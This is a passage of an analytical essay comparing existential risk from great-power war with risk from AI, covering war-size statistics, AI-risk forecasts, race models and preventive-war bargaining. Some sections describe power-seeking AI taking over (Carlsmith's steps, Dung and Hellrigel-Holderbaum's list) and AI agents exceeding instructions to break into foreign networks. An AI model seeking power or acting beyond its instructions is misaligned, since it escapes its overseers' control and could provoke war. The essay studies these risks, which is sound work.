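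Very large civil wars tended to subside, perhaps because rebels run short of recruits and money. The researchers found no such tendency in large wars between states, which can conscript soldiers, raise taxes and draw in allies. If that is right, a clash between great powers could start small and still become huge. But the evidence on wars between states is thin, with only 97 yearly changes from 18 conflicts, and the researchers had to adjust their civil-war model to match the larger wars. None of those conflicts was an all-out war between nuclear powers, whose leaders would have an unusually strong reason to stop.

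### From a large war to extinction

Braumoeller extended the power law far beyond any war on record and estimated that each new war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction. Clauset's figures give almost the same answer. About 54% of wars reach the threshold of 7,061 battle deaths. A war with 8 billion battle deaths would be 1.13 million times that threshold, so the chance that a war above the threshold becomes that large is 1.13 million to the power of −0.53, or about 0.0006. Multiplying by 54% gives roughly a 1 in 3,000 chance for each war.

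If a new war begins every two years, 50 will begin in a century. The chance that at least one of them causes extinction is

1 − (1 − 1/3,300)⁵⁰ ≈ 1.5%

80,000 Hours gives reasons why this estimate could be too low. The database counts only battle deaths, but large wars also kill many civilians. If one civilian died for every soldier, 4 billion battle deaths would be enough for extinction. Under the power law, a war of that size is about 1.4 times as likely as one with 8 billion battle deaths, which would raise the estimate to about 2.2%. The model is also based on wars fought with cannon and horses, which are weak evidence of what nuclear or biological weapons could do.

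Clare nevertheless thinks 1.5% is too high. An extinction-level war would have to be more than 100 times as large as the Second World War. Armies would face enormous logistical problems long before a war reached that size, and almost any leader would want to stop before everyone was dead. A power law also has no upper limit. It makes the step from 800 million deaths to 8 billion exactly as likely as the step from 8 billion to 80 billion, even though 80 billion deaths are impossible with today's population.

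Other curves fit the known wars about as well as the power law but make extreme wars much rarer. Vasco Grilo's essay *Can a war cause human extinction* fits 111 types of distribution to yearly war deaths as a share of world population, and the estimated risk of extinction depends heavily on which one is used. The power law gave a 0.0122% chance of extinction per year, close to an earlier estimate of Clare's. A more flexible relative of the power law gave zero, and there are theoretical reasons to use it for extreme events. Grilo's own estimate was the median of all the results, about 1 in 16 trillion per year.

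Taking the median gives the pessimistic models almost no influence on the estimate. In Grilo's example, 33 models give an average yearly risk of about 1 in 9 trillion, and one more gives 0.0219%. Adding that model raises the average more than ten millionfold, to about 1 in 155,000, but barely changes the median. Grilo prefers the median so that a single badly calibrated model doesn't determine the answer. Someone who gives the power law even a 3% chance of being right has good reason to prefer the average, because that 3% accounts for nearly all of the danger.

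In a reply, Clare accepted that his earlier estimates were too high, but he thought Grilo's was much too low. He argued that globalisation and new weapons such as machine guns and bombs made the Second World War much larger than earlier wars, so it was not simply an unlucky draw from the same distribution as 19th-century wars. He also argued that anyone starting from odds of 1 in many trillions would need implausibly strong evidence to reach an estimate that reflected the danger of today's arsenals. Grilo answered that his number was a starting point drawn from past wars, not a final judgement, and noted that the area nuclear powers could destroy in a first strike had fallen by 89% since 1962. Clare's objection is stronger, because past wars involved few nuclear weapons and so cannot show how much harm a large nuclear or biological war might do.

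Clare uses a different method for each end of his published range. For the low end, he starts with an estimate that nuclear weapons pose a 0.01% risk of existential catastrophe over the next century, and assigns half of that, 0.005%, to escalation in a major conflict. He then assumes about the same risk from each of five sources: conventional war, nuclear war, bioweapons, AI and future weapons. The total is 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. For the high end, he lowers Braumoeller's 1.5% to 1%. He then doubles both ends to allow for wars that leave survivors but permanently damage humanity's prospects, which gives 0.05% to 2% this century.

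Clare makes clear that the doubling is a guess, and the top of the range is 40 times the bottom. The range covers only catastrophes caused directly by war, so it leaves out cases in which tension between states makes an AI disaster more likely without a war.

### How likely a loss of control is

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in late 2023 with 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was about 16%. Others estimated the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause this, and their median answer was 10%.

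Those medians are inconsistent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Naming a specific mechanism probably made the danger easier to imagine, and the gap suggests that wording alone can change the answer by a factor of two. Only about 15% of the people the researchers contacted took part, and expertise in building AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects on civilisation.

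Forecasting tournaments try to address the second problem. In 2022, Karger and colleagues brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions. Participants made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them over several months. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports the results. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

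The debates did little to close the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues then selected 22 people who disagreed strongly and asked them to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups had seen each other's best arguments, so ignorance of those arguments cannot explain the difference.

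Individuals have also published estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), gave a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next 100 years. He presented it as a judgement about the order of magnitude. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the question into six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

- It becomes possible by 2070 to build AI systems that plan strategically and have powerful abilities (65%).
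- Developers have strong incentives to build them (80%).
- It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some misaligned systems seek power over people in damaging ways (65%).
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- The result is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. His method makes it easier to see where people disagree. A reader who thinks alignment will be easy, and changes only the third step, from 40% to 4%, gets 0.5%. But a long chain of steps can make the total misleadingly low, because each added step can multiply it by a number less than one.

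| Estimate | Event and period | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI advances, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, differently worded question | Same outcome from inability to control AI, no deadline | 10% |
| AI experts (Karger and colleagues, 2022 tournament) | Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, same tournament | Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | 0.38% |
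| Concerned and sceptical groups (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Existential catastrophe caused by AI, by 2100 | 20% and 0.12% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, by 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, within 100 years | 10% |

Most of these numbers predate the AI systems of the past three years. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, partially checked the forecasters by comparing their short-range forecasts with what had happened. The median superforecaster had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% less, but only a modest one, because AI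 can progress quickly without humans losing control of it. The institute also found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views of extinction risk.

The safer way to rank war and AI is to compare one group's estimates of both dangers, because a tendency to guess high or low affects both estimates. Ranking them by Clare's 2% and the researchers' 5% would be a mistake, because those figures are answers to different questions and each could easily be several times too high or too low.

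### Three ways to compare the harm

The tournament's forecasts allow a comparison between AI and war, with nuclear weapons as a proxy for the worst wars. Superforecasters gave a 0.074% chance that nuclear weapons would cause extinction by 2100, and experts gave 0.55%. Both groups rated extinction from AI about five times as likely. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, a hundredth of his figure for AI. Ranking the two by existential risk usually puts AI first, but combining the superforecasters' estimate for AI with the top of Clare's range for war reverses the order.

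Counting expected deaths among people now alive changes the comparison, because a war can kill hundreds of millions without threatening the species. The tournament also asked about catastrophes in which at least 10% of humanity dies within five years. The superforecasters rated nuclear weapons as the greater danger, at 4% against 2.13% for AI. The experts still rated AI higher, at 12% against 8% for nuclear weapons.

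To turn these answers into expected deaths, assume a population of 8 billion and suppose that a catastrophe short of extinction kills 20% of it, or 1.6 billion people. For the superforecasters, the expected deaths are:

- Nuclear weapons: 0.074% × 8 billion + (4% − 0.074%) × 1.6 billion ≈ 69 million
- AI: 0.38% × 8 billion + (2.13% − 0.38%) × 1.6 billion ≈ 58 million

The same forecasters who think AI is five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction therefore expect nuclear weapons to kill slightly more people. This order depends on the assumption that a typical catastrophe kills 20% of humanity. If it killed less than about 14%, AI would rank first. For the experts, the same calculation gives about 163 million deaths from nuclear weapons and 384 million from AI, so AI still ranks first. These figures are also approximate because the calculation subtracts one median from another.

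The calculation leaves out wars that kill less than 10% of humanity, which includes every war of the past two centuries. A 20% chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War would add 13 million expected deaths to the total for war. Some of the deaths counted for AI would come from people deliberately misusing it rather than from loss of control. A catastrophe in the 2090s would also kill fewer of the people alive today, since many will have died of other causes by then.

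If war deaths follow a power law with an exponent α below 2, the average toll is infinite unless one sets a limit on how large a war can be. The expected toll then depends on that limit. With Clauset's estimate of α, raising the limit from 80 million battle deaths to 8 billion makes the expected toll of each war nearly nine times as high. Even a donor who cares only about people now living therefore has to decide how much weight to give to wars larger than any so far.

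The third measure is lasting change in who holds power. A war can cause this without being unusually deadly. Fascists controlled several of the most powerful countries before the Second World War, and the victors founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund and adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Clare worries that an authoritarian winner of the next such war could use digital surveillance to make its rule permanent. He puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at 30%. If such a war had a 1 in 30 chance of leading to permanent authoritarian rule, that would add one percentage point to the existential risk, which is half of the top of his range.

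The 1 in 30 figure is only an illustration, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real one. Clare acknowledges that the Second World War shows a war can also have good political effects, so an analyst would have to subtract the chance of a better settlement from the chance of a worse one.

The researchers' survey, by contrast, includes a lasting change of power, because its question covers the permanent disempowerment of humanity as well as extinction. A company or government could also take control of everyone else by using AI that obeyed it perfectly. None of the figures for loss of control ought to include that case, and preventing it would take more than making AI systems do what their owners intend.

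## How rivalry between states raises the risk from AI, and the reverse

Clare's range of 0.05% to 2% leaves out the AI disasters that rivalry could cause without a war. Friendlier governments would have less reason to let developers skip safety tests and could agree on limits more easily. This indirect benefit is the strongest argument for shifting effort towards conflict prevention, and it holds even if a great-power war is unlikely.

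Ord's estimates suggest that the indirect effect could be large. He puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6 and attributes about a tenth of it to great-power war, though that share is only a guess. A tenth would be 1.7 percentage points, about 17 times his estimate of the risk from nuclear war. Most of the risk he attributes to great-power war must therefore come through something other than nuclear weapons, such as engineered diseases or AI that states develop in haste.

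### Clare's pathway model

In 2022, Clare tried to replace that kind of guess with a chain of smaller ones. He traced the routes from great-power rivalry to an existential catastrophe before 2100 and put a probability on each step. Most of the danger came from weapons that nobody has invented yet:

| Step | Without a great-power war | With a great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents a transformative military technology | Over 50% | Over 50% |
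| A state deploys it | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Its use causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

The other routes added little to Clare's estimate. He thought that even a large nuclear exchange had perhaps a 5% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter. If a war happened, he gave a 1% chance that it would lead to a global totalitarian takeover and a 1% chance that such a takeover would be permanent. Together these make 1 in 10,000, far below the 1 in 30 used earlier as an illustration. He thought a second disaster was about equally unlikely to finish off a world weakened by war. The total was between 1% and 2%, and more than 99% of it came from future weapons.

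The total is close to Ord's 1.7 percentage points, but Clare knew Ord's work, so the match is weak confirmation. Preventing war would also not remove the whole 1–2%, because some of these weapons might cause a catastrophe in peacetime. An example can use Clare's estimate at the time of a 35% chance of war, and a 60% chance that someone invents such a weapon. If there is a war, the weapon has a 50% chance of being deployed and, once deployed, an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe. Without a war, those chances are 15% and 5%. These figures lie within Clare's ranges but are otherwise arbitrary. The risk of catastrophe is then 2.4% with a war and 0.45% without one, or 1.13% overall. Preventing every great-power war would remove 0.68 percentage points, about 60% of the total.

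Clare's model leaves out tension that never leads to war. He thought such tension could make cooperation harder and speed up the development of dangerous technology. But he also thought it might help, because rival states would adopt a wider variety of policies, so they would be less likely to make the same mistake, and they might develop defences sooner. He was too unsure of the net effect to estimate it. Some of the academics he consulted disliked the model because it had no feedback, such as new weapons making rivals more hostile. The model also treats AI as one future weapon among many. It therefore does not estimate how much rivalry adds to the risk of losing control of AI, which the case for conflict prevention depends on.

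### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study that effect. It models a race between teams, which could be states or companies, to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

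A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. They are in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ *µ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*, a difference of *e* × *s*, so the team gains ε × *e* × *s* ÷ *µ*. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε, which costs the team ε ÷ 2. When the gain equals the cost, neither team can do better by changing its choice alone, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. This happens when

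*s* = *µ* ÷ 2*e*

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both teams choose *s* = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With *e* = 0.5, both choose complete safety.

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the choice of safety level depends on how far ahead the leader is. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. To catch up, the other team would have to cut its safety to 0.2, which would make winning worth 0.2. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the other team has no reason to cut further. With an enmity of 1, the same leader would choose a safety level of only 0.2, leaving an 80% chance of disaster.

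The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have:

| What each team knows | *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | *µ* = 2, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 33% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% | 23% |

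The race is safer when *µ* is higher, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Halving enmity also lowers the risk wherever it isn't already zero, by anywhere from a sixth to all of it. More competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams instead of two, the 50% in the table becomes 80%.

These results support work on relations between rivals, because diplomats can try to reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. However, the model assumes that any team can have complete safety if it accepts a slower pace, so it covers only the danger that developers will not use the safety methods they have. If nobody yet knows how to align a powerful system, even two friendly states could lose control of it.

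### What later models change

Real races also involve luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the side with the lower score some chance of winning. If one side's score is higher by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 5, and a 99% chance if *m* is 50. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety brings a large gain in the chance of winning.

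Luck also changes how openness affects risk. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, letting each side see the other's capability raised the risk when *m* was above about 6 and lowered it when *m* was below that. Two states that discover they are close in capability may both cut corners on safety, while a state that discovers it is far behind may give up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built its own missiles in a hurry. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Reliable information might have prevented that build-up. But when the Soviet Union showed its progress openly by launching Sputnik, the United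 States sped up its own satellite programme. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so they show that the model can describe real races but do not test it.

In another version of the model, the losing side can also cause a disaster. Each side then benefits less from its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions. This version fits AI better than the original, because a laboratory in second place could also lose control of a system.

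*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), models the race over time. Two states gradually learn more about a technology, and in each period they can wait, deploy a weaker version that they understand well, or deploy the most powerful version they can build. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk. Before then, a failed deployment may harm both states.

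In this model, better safety knowledge can raise the total risk. If the most powerful version becomes a little safer, a state that would have waited may use it, and its rival may do the same. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. In their example, one state is ahead and enmity is 0.3. If using the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster each time, both states wait, and they deploy only the weaker version if the state that is behind catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version at once.

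The paper's settings imply that if safety research lowers the risk of each deployment from 21% to 16%, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, because the states stop waiting. Further research then reduces the chance of disaster, but it is still about 5% even when the risk of each deployment falls to 5%, the lowest value in the example.

This warning applies to small safety improvements in dangerous systems that states are holding back, not to safety research in general. If states already deploy everything they have, making it safer lowers the risk, and Stafford and colleagues find that this is more likely when enmity is high. Hostility between states can therefore make technical safety research more useful. Lowering enmity, unlike making AI safer, never raises the risk in their model.

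They also find that the most dangerous competitor can be one that is behind but still has a chance, because a state with no hope of winning gives up and a state that has caught up has room to be careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which tested human players, supports part of this. It reports that players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. Players in a game do not face the same consequences as a government, so the result is better evidence about the incentive than about how strongly states would respond to it.

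*The IAEA Solution* uses a related model to suggest one way out of this rivalry. The state that is behind gives up one kind of technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries. Both sides can have good reason to keep this bargain without anyone enforcing it, but when the rewards of winning are high, it works only when the gap between them is of certain sizes.

### Counting the indirect benefit

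An example with invented numbers shows how much the indirect benefit could matter. Suppose the existential risk from AI is 10%, and 3 percentage points of that exist only because states are rivals. Suppose also that war poses a further direct risk of 1%, and that both this 1% and the 3 points are proportional to the level of rivalry.

Reducing rivalry by 1% would then remove 0.04 percentage points of risk (1% of 4). Without the indirect effect through AI, it would remove only 0.01. Reducing AI risk by 1% through technical research would remove 0.10 percentage points (1% of 10). The link to AI makes conflict prevention four times as valuable in this example, but a 1% cut in rivalry is still worth less than half as much as a 1% cut in AI risk.

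The comparison depends on the 30%:

| Share of AI risk due to rivalry | Benefit of a 1% cut in rivalry | Compared with a 1% cut in AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 points | 0.1 times |
| 10% | 0.02 points | 0.2 times |
| 30% | 0.04 points | 0.4 times |
| 60% | 0.07 points | 0.7 times |
| 90% | 0.10 points | Equal |

If the share is 30%, diplomacy is the better use of money when cutting rivalry by 1% costs less than 40% as much as cutting AI risk by 1%. If the share is 10%, that threshold falls to 20%. The table does not include the cost of either cut.

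The risk at stake is 10 percentage points in AI safety and 4 in conflict prevention, but the total is 11 because 3 of the points belong to both fields. Work in either field can remove those 3 points, so adding 10 and 4 to get 14 counts them twice.

Progress in one field also lowers the value of further progress in the other. If safety research halved every part of the AI risk, rivalry would account for 1.5 points of it, and a 1% cut in rivalry would remove 0.025 points of risk instead of 0.04. If diplomats halved the rivalry instead, AI risk would fall to 8.5%, and a 1% cut in AI risk would remove 0.085 points.

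The assumption that risk is proportional to rivalry is also doubtful. In the race between two teams, halving enmity sometimes removed all the risk and sometimes only a sixth of it. Some people doubt that racing makes war more likely at all. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises the case for racing without safety rules, traces that case to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski. He argued that a clearly stronger state need not fight to get what it wants and that a weaker one would be foolish to attack it. If he is right, a country that kept a large lead in AI might lower the risk of war while competing as hard as before.

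But that kind of deterrence requires both sides to know who is stronger. As Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two states could each expect to win. A lead also doesn't protect a state from a disaster caused by its own AI.

### Do states or companies cause the haste?

Companies would compete for customers and investors even if every government were on good terms. If that competition explains most of the haste in AI development, the 30% in the example is too high.

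Rendall and colleagues do not think that China is determined to race to superintelligence, although American politicians talk about a race with China. They note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The missile build-up of the 1950s shows that a race can be dangerous even when one side has misjudged the other, and that better information might do as much good as a formal agreement.

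There are several reasons to think companies matter more. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the rising cost of training has moved the most advanced research from universities to a handful of technology firms. In 2022, Clare did not think military AI amounted to an arms race. One estimate put the US Defense Department's spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Companies can also put market share ahead of safety without any foreign rival. For example, Stafford and colleagues, citing a whistleblower's claims, say Facebook knowingly used algorithms that promoted posts likely to make people angry.

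Haste might also outlast the rivalry. Fear of a German bomb was a main reason for the Manhattan Project, but Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a historical account that says the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. By then, the project had its own momentum. AI companies that have already raised money and hired staff to build the next system might do the same even if relations with China improved.

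The two kinds of competition also intensify each other. Rivalry between states gives companies an argument against regulation, and without regulation companies can compete unchecked. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Meta would profit from some of those actions. If rivalry between states eased, companies would still want to move fast, but a government could restrain them without worrying as much about falling behind.

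The share of AI risk due to rivalry therefore depends on how much of the risk comes from haste, and how much of that haste would end if states stopped competing. If haste causes half the risk and 60% of it would end, the share is 30%, as in the example. If companies kept up most of the pace and only 20% of the haste ended, the share would be 10%, and a 1% cut in rivalry would be worth 0.02 points. These numbers are also invented. The race models cannot supply better ones, because the teams in them could be either states or companies.

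The evidence that companies cause much of the haste is stronger than the evidence that the haste would stop if states became friendlier. A share well below 30% is easier to defend than one well above it. The effect of better relations also depends on what diplomats do with them. A general improvement in trust might not affect the race between companies, while an agreement that both governments enforce on their own developers would slow it directly.

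### When an AI system starts the crisis

AI can also worsen relations between states. Rendall and colleagues argue that military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A state may also be tempted to attack first if it fears that its rival will soon overtake it. These dangers exist even if every AI system does what its owner wants.

Loss of control adds another danger. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, might break into a foreign computer network that nobody told it to enter. This would resemble the American U-2 that strayed into Soviet airspace during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The targeted government would see an intrusion from a rival country and would have to guess whether someone had ordered it. The rival government might not know about the intrusion at first, and if it later denied ordering it, the denial would sound the same as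 a false one.

Digital weapons have already escaped the control of states that made them. Stafford and colleagues recall that criminals stole cyberweapons developed by the US government and used them around the world. They also describe how a system that analyses intelligence might wrongly predict an attack and recommend striking first. If both sides used such systems, the systems could react to each other faster than people could step in. Stock-trading programs have caused sudden market crashes in this way.

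Most intrusions would probably not lead to war, since states often spy on each other's computers without fighting over it. The danger would be greatest if an agent entered a military network during a crisis, especially a network that controls nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without realising that someone had compromised its systems.

Technical researchers could help by making agents less likely to go beyond their instructions, and by designing records that show what an agent did and who gave it orders. Diplomats could help by setting up a channel for one government to show these records to the other, and by agreeing in advance on how to report an accident.

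This link also means that technical safety work does something to prevent war, but including that benefit changes the worked example very little. Suppose half of the 1% direct risk from war came from AI systems acting against instructions, and safety research reduced this part at the same rate as the rest of the AI risk. A 1% cut in AI risk would then be worth 0.105 points instead of 0.10. The benefit would matter more to someone who counts lives and not only existential risk.

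### Smaller wars

Most research on AI and war concerns great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether other conflicts deserve more attention, including civil wars, proxy wars, wars between smaller states and wars between a great power and a smaller one. The usual assumption is that these conflicts matter far less for catastrophic risk. The researchers test that assumption against the alternative that these conflicts matter at least a tenth as much as great-power conflict, and they divide the question into three hypotheses.

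The researchers' first hypothesis is that smaller conflicts make great-power war more likely. Great powers may back opposite sides, become more suspicious of each other, or use the conflict to test military AI. To model direct escalation, they multiply four quantities: the rate of smaller conflicts, the chance that great powers join on opposing sides, the chance that the conflict then escalates, and the chance that efforts to calm it fail.

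Suppose there are 60 conflicts a year, great powers take opposite sides in 10% of them, and 5% of those escalate. If crisis managers succeed 95% of the time, the expected number of great-power wars is 60 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.015 a year. If they succeed only 90% of the time, the expected number doubles. These figures are invented, and the researchers recommend applying the formula to particular pairs of countries instead of the whole world, but the example shows how much a small decline in crisis management can matter. No proxy conflict led to a great-power war during the Cold War. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to careful and sometimes barely successful management. That management relied on having hours to make decisions, and AI could shorten that time.

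The second hypothesis concerns catastrophic terrorism. Fighters in a war learn practical skills they could not get from a computer, and may pass them on. In Mexico, drone attacks by drug cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022. But the researchers say that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread so far.

Their third hypothesis is that smaller wars make losing control of AI more harmful. An army under pressure might deploy a system before testing it properly. A government that had lost officials in a long war might let AI take over their work. The confusion of war could also make it harder to notice or stop a system that was acting against instructions. The researchers call this the most speculative part of their argument and give no estimate for it.

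They conclude that the evidence does not support the usual assumption for great-power war or terrorism, and that the question of losing control needs more work. This conclusion is limited because they judge whether each risk rises, not by how much. They never estimate the risk from great-power conflict, so they cannot show that smaller conflicts reach a tenth of it. All three hypotheses also depend on smaller states or armed groups getting hold of very capable AI, and they do not predict when that might happen. They warn that adding their pathways together could count the same danger twice, because the pathways share causes such as the spread of AI.

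If their first hypothesis is right, though, the boundary between preventing small wars and preventing great-power war is less clear than it looks from the funding figures. Aid to a conflict where great powers back opposite sides would then also count towards preventing great-power war.

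## Whether aligned AI would prevent a war between great powers

A state whose AI systems obey it perfectly can still start a war, or frighten a rival into starting one. Several researchers therefore argue that success in technical safety would not be enough to avoid a catastrophe. Their argument has five steps:

- Alignment makes an AI system do what its owner wants.
- The owners will be rival states, or companies under those states.
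- Obedient AI can quickly shift the balance of power between them.
- A state that expects to fall far behind has a motive to attack while it still can.
- Solving alignment therefore leaves the danger of war in place.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make this argument as part of a wider one about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad: misaligned systems could take over, someone could use obedient systems to seize power, a state could launch a preventive war, rapid change could weaken institutions until society collapsed, or people could willingly hand decisions to AI until they no longer governed themselves. Solving alignment would by itself remove only the first danger, though obedient AI might help with the other four.

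### Who the system obeys

Alignment means obedience to an owner almost by definition. Some philosophers hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would go beyond obedience and adopt the values that impartial, rational people would hold. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligence leads to moral insight, and that a system could have the insight without acting on it. They expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's.

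The owners of advanced AI may not be states, since private companies build the leading American systems. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use AGI from an American laboratory. If they did, they would have less reason to fear it as a weapon. But a government that thought its survival was at stake could take control of a company, and a rival would have to plan for that.

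The speed of the shift in power is the most doubtful part of the argument. People who want their country to race usually assume that AGI would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question this by dividing AI progress into numbered levels. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Large leads are also hard to keep, because rivals can steal the finished model. On a five-level scale of information security, AI companies are at about level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would keep out a well-resourced state. The lead might still grow quickly in an "intelligence explosion", where AI systems begin to design better AI systems.

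A shift far smaller than world domination can be enough to cause a war.

### Why the two sides cannot strike a bargain

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting. In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on one. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

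Suppose states A and B both want a region worth 100 in total, of which 20 comes in the next year and 80 in all later years. A war would permanently settle who owns it. Each side would have a 50% chance of winning and would lose 10 in the fighting. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each side, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40.

Now suppose A is building an AI system that will raise its chance of winning to 90% after the first year. If B waits, it can get at most the full 20 this year. After that, fighting for the remaining 80 would be worth 0.9 × 80 − 10 = 62 to A, so A would accept nothing less, leaving B at most 18. Waiting therefore gives B at most 38 in total, or only 20 if A takes everything later. Fighting now gives B 40, so B attacks.

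Both sides would prefer a deal in which B gets 20 now and 30 later, which leaves each with 50. But B knows that once A is stronger, A could get 62 by fighting instead of the agreed 50. Neither state is mistaken about anything, and neither has to be especially aggressive.

The result depends on how far power shifts and how much war costs. The table assumes that A gives B all of the first year's value:

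| How the situation changes | B fights now | B waits | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance rises to 90%, war costs each side 10 | 40 | 20 to 38 | Attacks |
| A's chance rises to 70%, war costs each side 10 | 40 | 34 to 54 | Depends on what it expects A to concede |
| A's chance rises to 60%, war costs each side 10 | 40 | 42 to 62 | Waits |
| A's chance rises to 90%, war costs each side 50 | 0 | 20 to 78 | Waits |

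Alignment affects this calculation because A gains strength only if its system works as intended. Suppose A shelves the system if it proves unreliable, so the odds stay even and the two states split the later 80 equally. If the system works, A takes all 80. When B thinks the system has a 40% chance of working, waiting is worth 20 + 0.6 × 40 = 44, and B waits. In this example, safety research causes a war if it raises that chance to 90%, because waiting is then worth only 24 and B attacks.

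Alignment can also prevent a war. Suppose that A's system would escape control if it were unreliable, costing B 100, and that war would cost each side 50. Fighting is then worth 0 to B. If the system has a 40% chance of working, waiting is worth 20 − 0.6 × 100 = −40, so B attacks to stop the project. At 90%, waiting is worth 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 10, so B does not attack. The effect of better alignment on the chance of an attack therefore depends on whether B fears A's success or A's failure more.

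### How likely a preventive attack is

The most direct study of the danger is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by Burdette and Demelash (2025), two researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation. They analysed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They thought states were more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

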